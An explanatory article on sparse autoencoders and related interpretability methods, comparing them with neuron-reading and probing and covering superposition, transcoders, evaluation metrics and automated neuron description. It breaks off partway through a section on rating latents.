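# What sparse feature-discovery methods reveal about language models that neurons and probes did not

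## Neurons, probes and sparse dictionaries: what each one reads

Sparse feature discovery is a family of methods for studying what happens inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher records the model's internal activity on a large body of text, then trains a second, simpler network to rebuild each record from a few parts, chosen from a stock of thousands or millions. The second network learns these parts without being told what they should be. Researchers then look at when each part is active and can often identify what it responds to, such as a language, a topic or a kind of surname.

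The best-known sparse feature-discovery method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which several groups applied to language models in 2023. Researchers already had two common ways to study a model's internals. They could look for what activates a single neuron, or they could choose a concept beforehand and train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the model's activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split in the wider field, between researchers who start from a component and look for its role and those who start from a role and look for the component. Neuron-reading and sparse dictionaries both start from components, while probing starts from roles. Researchers still dispute how much the sparse methods have added to the older ones, and it is hard to follow that dispute without knowing what each method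 measures.

### What there is to read

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then revises the list, and a final step turns it into probabilities for the next token. An activation vector is the list the model computes at one layer for one token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

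Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its initial value and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no computing itself and is the only channel between layers.

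The MLP block first multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Finally, the block multiplies the list by another matrix to get back to the stream's length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, measured after the nonlinear function.

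There is much less reason to look for meaning in the entries of the residual stream than in those entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate every vector in the stream and adjust all the matrices that read from it or write to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect any single entry of the stream to mean more than any other direction in the space.

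The same trick fails inside the MLP block because ReLU acts on each axis separately, so the result depends on where the axes are. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, though the answer may not be simple.

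(In practice the stream is a little less uniform than the rotation argument implies. Tim Dettmers had noticed that in large transformers certain coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, went looking for the cause, and trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. Those models performed essentially as well as the original, and the heavy-tailed values disappeared from the stream. The likeliest culprit is Adam, a standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one weight at a time. A transformer has no need of special coordinates in the stream, then, even if ordinary training leaves some there.)

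### Three questions to put to the same numbers

To find out what makes a neuron fire, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model, collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. The method needs no labels, and a neuron is indisputably part of the model. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

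*Can one read this concept off the activity?* Here the researcher needs labelled examples: sentences in the past tense and sentences in other tenses, say. The model processes them, the researcher saves the activation vectors, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the vector. In its simplest form the classifier is a weighted sum that a squashing function σ turns into a probability:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

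The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activation vectors. That direction can align with a single neuron or combine a thousand of them, so polysemantic neurons are no obstacle to such a probe.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), however, reviews reasons not to read too much into a probe's high accuracy. A flexible probe may memorise its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by giving the words random labels, retraining the probe and measuring how far its accuracy falls. They found that nonlinear probes could combine high accuracy with a small fall, which suggests that the probes had learned the task themselves rather than reading the answer from the model's representations. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built datasets on which a property did not help with the model's task, and found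 that probes could still learn to predict it. Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has labelled.

Sparse methods look for the recurring parts that make up a model's activity. They learn a dictionary, a set of directions such that each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of just a few of them. The researcher doesn't have to supply labels or assume that neurons are the right units, but ends up with a very large number of unnamed directions.

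### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vectors it works on. Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, its encoder computes $M$ numbers:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is a latent, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength at which latent $i$ is active. The encoder gets that strength by comparing $x$ with a direction of the latent's own (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$), shifting the result by a bias and cutting off anything below zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

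$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the dictionary direction of latent $i$, a column of the decoder's matrix. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the latents' strengths is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild a vector, most of which use many latents at once and explain nothing. The penalty favours reconstructions that use few latents.

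Halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would cut the penalty without making anything sparser. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues hold each $d_i$ at length one. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP block of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

The loss has no term for meaning or for how the language model later uses the vector. Bricken and colleagues count the second omission as an advantage, because each direction's later effects can then serve as an independent check.

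### Three features in two dimensions

Take a space with two neurons for axes, and suppose the model stores three features in it, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

(The 0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded. The neurons here can go negative, which is impossible after a ReLU but normal in many newer MLP designs.)

If feature 2 is active at strength 2 and the others are off, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73), so both neurons respond. The −1 on neuron 1 is ambiguous, because feature 3 at strength 2 would produce the same value. Feature 1 would push the neuron the other way. Someone cataloguing what moves neuron 1 would therefore list three unrelated features. This makes neuron 1 polysemantic, even though the model is working normally.

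A probe could detect feature 2 if somebody had suspected the feature existed and labelled examples of it. The probe would learn to weight the neurons by about −0.5 and 0.87.

Now build an encoder out of the three directions, with a ReLU and no bias. It multiplies the vector (−1, 1.73) by each direction in turn:

- with $d_1$: −1, which the ReLU turns into 0
- with $d_2$: 0.5 + 1.5 = 2
- with $d_3$: 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0

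The output is (0, 2, 0), exactly right, and it took three latents to describe what two neurons were doing. (This encoder got its directions for free. A real SAE has to find them, which it can do if most of the data lies along the three rays, because then those three directions give the lowest loss.)

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73) and the encoder returns (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their true strength. This happens because each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the others, so every active feature lowers the readings for the other two by half its own strength. If feature 1 is at 2 and feature 2 is at 0.8, the reading for feature 2 is −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the encoder misses feature 2. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vector is zero and the encoder detects none of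 them.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, then two or more are active on only about 1% of the tokens where any is active. If each is active on half the tokens, the figure is 57%. So the method depends on the model's own features being sparse, and can't just impose sparsity through the penalty.

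A more thorough search could handle the collision better, because it would find (2, 2, 0), the list of non-negative strengths with the fewest nonzero entries that gives (1, 1.73). Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of this kind but chose the simpler encoder, partly because they worried that a strong search might find features the model itself can't access. An MLP neuron processes its input much as the encoder does, with one multiplication and a nonlinear function, so if the encoder can't separate two features, it's plausible that the next layer has trouble too.

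### Polysemanticity is the observation, superposition one explanation

The example is a case of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This works because the features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this. Whether large language models do it, and to what extent, has not been established.

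Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though people often confuse the two terms. If two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features. There is no superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features, and a rotation separates the features perfectly.

Bricken and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and reads text where exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore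 favors the polysemantic neuron. Although an SAE can separate overlapping features, no dictionary could separate A from B here, because the neuron is in the same state for both.

The residual stream has no neurons in the strict sense, so the term "polysemantic neuron" doesn't apply to it, but it can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

### Other versions, and transcoders

The original ReLU design also makes active latents read too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage, which is separate from the half-strength readings above. Suppose a single latent should be active at strength $s$. The loss is then $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true strength of 2 comes out as 1.9. The penalty lowers every active latent on every token, whether or not there is a collision.

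Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid shrinkage with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, they can train on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK SAEs to study reasoning in language models and gives shrinkage as the reason for choosing them.

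*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass unchanged. Suppose the encoder's raw reading for a latent is 2 when the feature is present and 0.3 when it's absent. A ReLU lets the false 0.3 through, and lowering the bias by 0.3 to remove it also reduces the 2 to 1.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 2 and 0. The penalty in this version counts the active latents, whatever their strengths. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow, so training uses an estimate of how the average loss changes when a threshold moves slightly. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK did at the same sparsity.

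Transcoders change the target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the ReLU encoder, the decoder and the L1 penalty, but train the network to take in what an MLP block takes in and predict what the block puts out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$. An SAE describes the state of the model at one point. A transcoder stands in for one step of its computation, which makes it the more natural tool for tracing how one latent leads to another.

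### Measuring a dictionary

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list two numbers among the usual measures of all these networks. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

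where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector and the sums run over many tokens. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The two measures pull against each other: at a given dictionary size, fewer active latents generally means a worse reconstruction.

For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs and a type of transcoder on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users choose the dictionaries with about 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60, so fewer than one latent in 4,000 is active on any one token.

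Explained variance weighs all variation in the activations equally, whether or not the model depends on it. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the real activations. The dictionary preserved 98.2% of performance on a common measure that compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. But the patched model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, so the dictionary missed information that GPT-4 uses.

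### A latent is not yet a feature

Somebody who trains an SAE with 16,000 latents will get 16,000 latents. That number was a setting. So were $\lambda$ and the choice of text, and a different choice would have produced a different dictionary. Some latents may never do anything: Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% could go dead during training, meaning that they stopped activating at all, unless one took steps to prevent it. (With those steps, the figure for the 16-million dictionary was 7%.)

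A feature, by contrast, is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents. Calling a latent a feature is therefore a claim about the model that can be false. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers now call the dictionary's units "latents" because "feature" had come to mean several things, and that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and tentatively favoured defining features as properties that would each get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient way to describe them afterwards.

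A low loss doesn't show that a dictionary has found structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent (an L0 of 1, the sparsest possible) without finding any structure.

A latent that responds to something a person can recognise does not by itself show that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. They scored the latents on how well a written description predicts when each one is active. In many settings, the scores were close to those for latents from trained models. Many of the latents from the random transformers responded to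 just one or a few particular tokens.

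## What theory and earlier findings led researchers to expect

When several groups began training SAEs on language models in 2023, they had good reason to expect success. Researchers had been finding meaningful directions in vectors for a decade, some of them by using sparse dictionaries. The superposition hypothesis offered a reason why single neurons would be hard to interpret and why a dictionary might do better. Finding a latent for a familiar concept was therefore not surprising by itself.

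### Directions in word vectors

A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that stands for a word. A program learns it from the words that tend to appear nearby in a large body of text, and each word has the same vector in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words often corresponds to a roughly constant difference between their vectors. For example, if you take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the result is very close to the vector for "queen", even though the program was given no labels for gender.

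The regularity was less consistent than that example suggests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% on some analogy tests but scored below 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Analogy tests are also limited to relations that somebody has already thought of.

Sparse coding, an older method related to the SAE, doesn't have that limitation. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) learned a dictionary for existing word vectors with nearly the same loss as an SAE's. The main difference is that the program has no encoder and searches directly for how strongly each dictionary entry contributes to each word's vector. It turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, more than 90% of them zeros.

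To test whether people could interpret the new dimensions, the researchers gave three judges sets of five words. Four of the words ranked highest on one dimension and the fifth, the intruder, ranked low on it. (In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity".) Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judges picked the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. The test covered only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, so it doesn't show how interpretable a typical dimension was. The sparse vectors also did better as inputs to other language tasks, by 4.2 points on average.

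In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how a single vector represents a word with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean a garment or a drawn match. Assuming a simple statistical model of how text is written, they proved that the word's vector should be close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. A sense that accounts for three-quarters of a word's uses should get a weight of about 0.75.

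They checked this by merging pairs of unrelated words into single made-up words, retraining, and comparing each new vector with the predicted one. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was about 0.9 when they merged ten pairs and stayed above 0.7 when they merged 30,000 pairs (about 90% of the vocabulary).

If senses add up like this, sparse coding should be able to separate them. Arora and colleagues learned about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms, in a 300-dimensional space, and allowed each word at most five. "Tie" got one atom near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "goalless" and "equaliser", and one near "wires" and "cables". Another, near "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake, and such mistakes were common in a word's last atom or two. About 100 atoms seemed meaningless. The researchers chose 2,000 because, at about that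 size, runs from different random starts produced largely the same atoms.

### A dictionary for a transformer

Transformers compute a separate vector for each word in each sentence, so it wasn't obvious that any of this would carry over. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Because each layer adds to the output of the layers below, they trained one dictionary of directions on the outputs of all the layers together. They then examined the passages where each direction was most active.

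One direction picked out the word "left". At the bottom of the model it responded to every sense of the word, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "the mob eventually left". Yun and colleagues tested it on a corpus hand-labelled for part of speech. A classifier using only this direction's activation scored 96.5 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, at telling the verb from other uses. A version of BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging scored 96.3. The method had found the direction without labels, and the direction identified the verb about as well as the supervised model did. However, the test covered only one word, and the classifier still needed labels to set its cut-off.

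Other directions were stranger. One responded to unit conversions in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Such conversions made up none of its 200 strongest responses at layer 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another direction responded to repeated text, apparently whatever the text was, and another to the opening lines of biographies. Yun and colleagues argued that probes could never have found these directions, because a probe can only confirm structure that someone already suspects. Two years later, this was the main argument for SAEs. Yun and colleagues tested their directions by editing the text and didn't intervene on BERT's activity, so their results don't show whether BERT uses any of these directions.

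### What probes had found

Meanwhile, researchers had used probes to read many kinds of information from models' activity. Lee and colleagues mention that Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to recover distances between words in a sentence's parse tree, and that Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from Llama 2 and Pythia models. Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models.

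The evidence on facts was more mixed. Hernandez and colleagues found that one linear map could turn a model's vector for a country into the vector for its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives, although the model had learned both relations. Merullo and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, later found that these maps tend to exist for pairs that often appear together in the training data.

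A probe's result can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player about to move. A researcher who tried only black and white would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent the board linearly.

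High accuracy was hard to interpret too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran their random-label check, or control task, on part-of-speech probes for ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4.

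Low selectivity leaves us unable to tell whether the model has the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the control task itself, because it always gives "love" the same tag, though the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The paper argues that the ideal solver would therefore only memorise, which makes the task nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels.

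Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will produce a right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it.

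SAE training uses no labels, so an SAE can't memorise them. This appealed to researchers, although it removes only one of the ways they could fool themselves.

### The case for superposition

Sparse coding had worked on word vectors and on BERT. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, offered a reason why a network would store information in a way that suits sparse coding. The explanation starts from how rare most features are. Most tokens, for example, have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Language models store facts about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens, and giving each person a neuron would be wasteful.

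A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but if you allow angles slightly off 90 degrees, the number grows exponentially with $d$. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. Among a million random unit vectors in that space, fewer than a hundred of the 500 billion pairs would have a dot product larger than 0.1.

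Interference is the price. As with the three features in two dimensions, every active feature shifts the readings for the others, though here each overlap is small and can be positive or negative. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add up to noise of typical size

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.11, against a signal of 1. A cut-off of 0.5 then wrongly detects only about three in every million absent features. With 500 active features, the noise is 0.35, and the same cut-off wrongly detects about one absent feature in 13.

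Rarity also makes the trade worthwhile. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates the errors that occur when one of two overlapping features is active from those that occur when both are. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, the single-feature errors and the benefit of storing a feature both shrink in proportion to $p$, while the errors from both being active shrink with $p^2$. For rare features, most of the error therefore comes from single features, and a network can filter it out.

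Elhage and colleagues showed the filtering at work. They trained a small network to squeeze 20 features into 5 dimensions and rebuild them, first multiplying by a matrix $W$ and then computing $\text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$. Each feature had an importance $I_i$, which set how much errors on it would cost. When exactly one feature is active at strength 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

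where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap would cost something, and the best network would store the five most important features and drop the rest. With it, a negative overlap costs nothing, and a slightly negative bias $b_j$ cancels a small positive one.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. When the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important ones at right angles to each other. As Elhage and colleagues made the features active less often, the networks began storing pairs of them in opposite directions, starting with the less important ones, and eventually put every feature in superposition.

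Training put features that tend to occur together at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. When there was very little room, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

Another of their toy networks had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Frequent features got neurons of their own, and as the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. The same network could contain both kinds. Many neurons had one main feature, which accounted for their strongest activations, and others that appeared only at weaker ones. Researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models. Judging a neuron by its top examples can therefore miss some of the features it responds to.

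How many features could a real model hold this way? *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model reads features only with dot products. Elhage and colleagues had derived a tighter limit for their own setting, in which each feature has a fixed probability $p$ of being active. Adding features then means that more are active at once, and up to a constant factor the number of features can't exceed

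$$\frac{d}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

This limit doubles when the number of dimensions doubles, and it grows by a factor of between six and seven when features become ten times rarer, appearing on one token in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would. Their evidence from real networks was indirect. Polysemantic neurons exist, and in one well-studied image network they are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Work from 2026 challenges the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues also named sparse coding as one way to undo superposition after training, but warned that it would be a huge engineering problem, that nobody would know how many features to look for, and that any interference left by training would remain.

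### The linear representation hypothesis

Word vectors, probes and superposition all rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that the differences between related words, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe can read the concept, such as whether a text is in English or French. The third is that adding a direction can change the concept, so that a model about to write "king" after "He is the" becomes more likely to write "queen".

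Park and colleagues proved that these meanings fit together if one measures angles in a suitable way. Ordinary angles are unsuitable because stretching the model's final vectors, and adjusting the last matrix to compensate, changes the angles without changing any predictions. In a Llama 2 model, they found directions for gender, translation between languages, and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a whole and its parts.

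Nobody has settled why such directions exist. Elhage and colleagues note that a network mostly multiplies by matrices, so a neuron can read a direction in one step, while reading a curved arrangement would take several. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a mathematical model of language to argue that linear structure comes from learning next-word probabilities rather than from the architecture. Both that analysis and the one by Park and colleagues apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

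They also doubt that the linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, is a hypothesis at all. Counterexamples have already refuted the claim that every feature is a direction, and nothing could refute the weaker claim that some features are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the model uses the feature or one can merely read it at that layer.

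### What to expect from a dictionary

Somebody who had read this work before training a sparse dictionary on a large language model could have made five predictions:

1. **Concepts lie along directions.** This had the most evidence behind it, even if some features, such as the days of the week, turn out not to be single directions.
2. **There are more of them than neurons.** The toy models showed how this could happen. The 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions fit the prediction, but Arora and colleagues chose that number themselves.
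3. **They are sparse.** The superposition argument needs this to be true. An SAE also imposes it, so sparse latents alone can't confirm it.
4. **Related ones lie close together.** Words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The toy models give weaker support, since features that occur together sit side by side only when space is short.
5. **Similar models share them.** Researchers had found neurons with matching roles in different networks. *Beyond the Black Box* also reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. Two separately trained models only approximate that.

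None of this predicted which features a particular model would have. Nothing in linguistics would have led Yun and colleagues to look for unit conversions, and no theory listed what a model a thousand times larger than BERT might represent. Researchers also did not know how many latents would be enough, or how much of a model's activity they would account for. Park and colleagues had connected reading a concept with changing it, but only at the last layer and for concepts defined by pairs of opposites. Researchers did not know whether increasing a latent that nobody had labelled would change a model's writing in a sensible way. The toy networks contained readable neurons as well as polysemantic ones, so the theory did not predict how much a dictionary would improve on the neurons in a real model.

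## Inspecting and rating features one by one

Researchers measured how much a dictionary improves on neurons by reading the text that activated each unit and judging whether the unit made sense. People mostly did this by hand until 2023. Since then, language models have done most of the describing and judging. Researchers can now rate thousands of units, but the ratings depend heavily on which examples the judge is given.

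### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2

Most of these studies borrow their method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 passages, and GPT-4 writes a short description of a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4 gets the description and some new passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity $\hat a_t$ and the real activity $a_t$ over all the tokens:

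$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activity, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Because most neurons are seldom active, random passages often contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, on a mix of random passages and the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

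OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and most of these were not very interesting. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the share of neurons scoring that high at 0.33%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a count of about 1,700, or 0.6%. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in deeper layers.

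A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, GPT-4 may have missed a pattern, or the second copy may have applied a good description badly. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, but an experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that the neurons were also part of the cause. They started from random directions in one layer, had GPT-4 describe each, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions in that layer well, but the result is hard to interpret because those directions were tuned to score well on the test.

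(These figures belong to 2023. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites newer work in which short descriptions do predict when neurons in a much larger model are strongly active.)

### Four thousand latents for 512 neurons

Five months later, Anthropic published the study by Bricken and colleagues of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents and began with a few whose subject a simple program can recognise, so they could check those latents on millions of tokens. They said they chose these latents because they were easy to test.

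One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training text. It makes up 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. The figure is 98% where the latent is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. The program's labels also allowed them to compare the latents with the neurons that behaved most like them:

| Latent | Correlation with the program's label | Neuron whose activity is most similar |
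|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | responds to a mixture of non-English languages |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it |
| Base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) | 0.38 | also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | the same neuron as for Arabic |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the program also counts hexadecimal strings as base64, and those strings have a separate latent.

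Somebody reading neurons would have missed most of this. When Bricken and colleagues searched the neurons' 20 strongest examples for Arabic, they found a single Arabic passage, in one neuron's list. They found no Hebrew in any neuron's top examples. Yet the model was using the information: when they set the Arabic latent to zero, its predictions of Arabic text got worse. (A concept can have its own neuron in one model and none in another. The same company had earlier found a base64 neuron in a different model.)

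The Hebrew latents show an advantage only over neurons, because a simple program can label Hebrew script, which would have made a probe easy to train. Other latents in the study are better evidence of an advantage over probes. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Training probes for those contexts would have required labeling them in advance, which nobody had a reason to do.

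A few well-chosen latents are weak evidence about the rest. To rate typical ones, an author scored 162 neurons and latents in random order, without knowing which were which.

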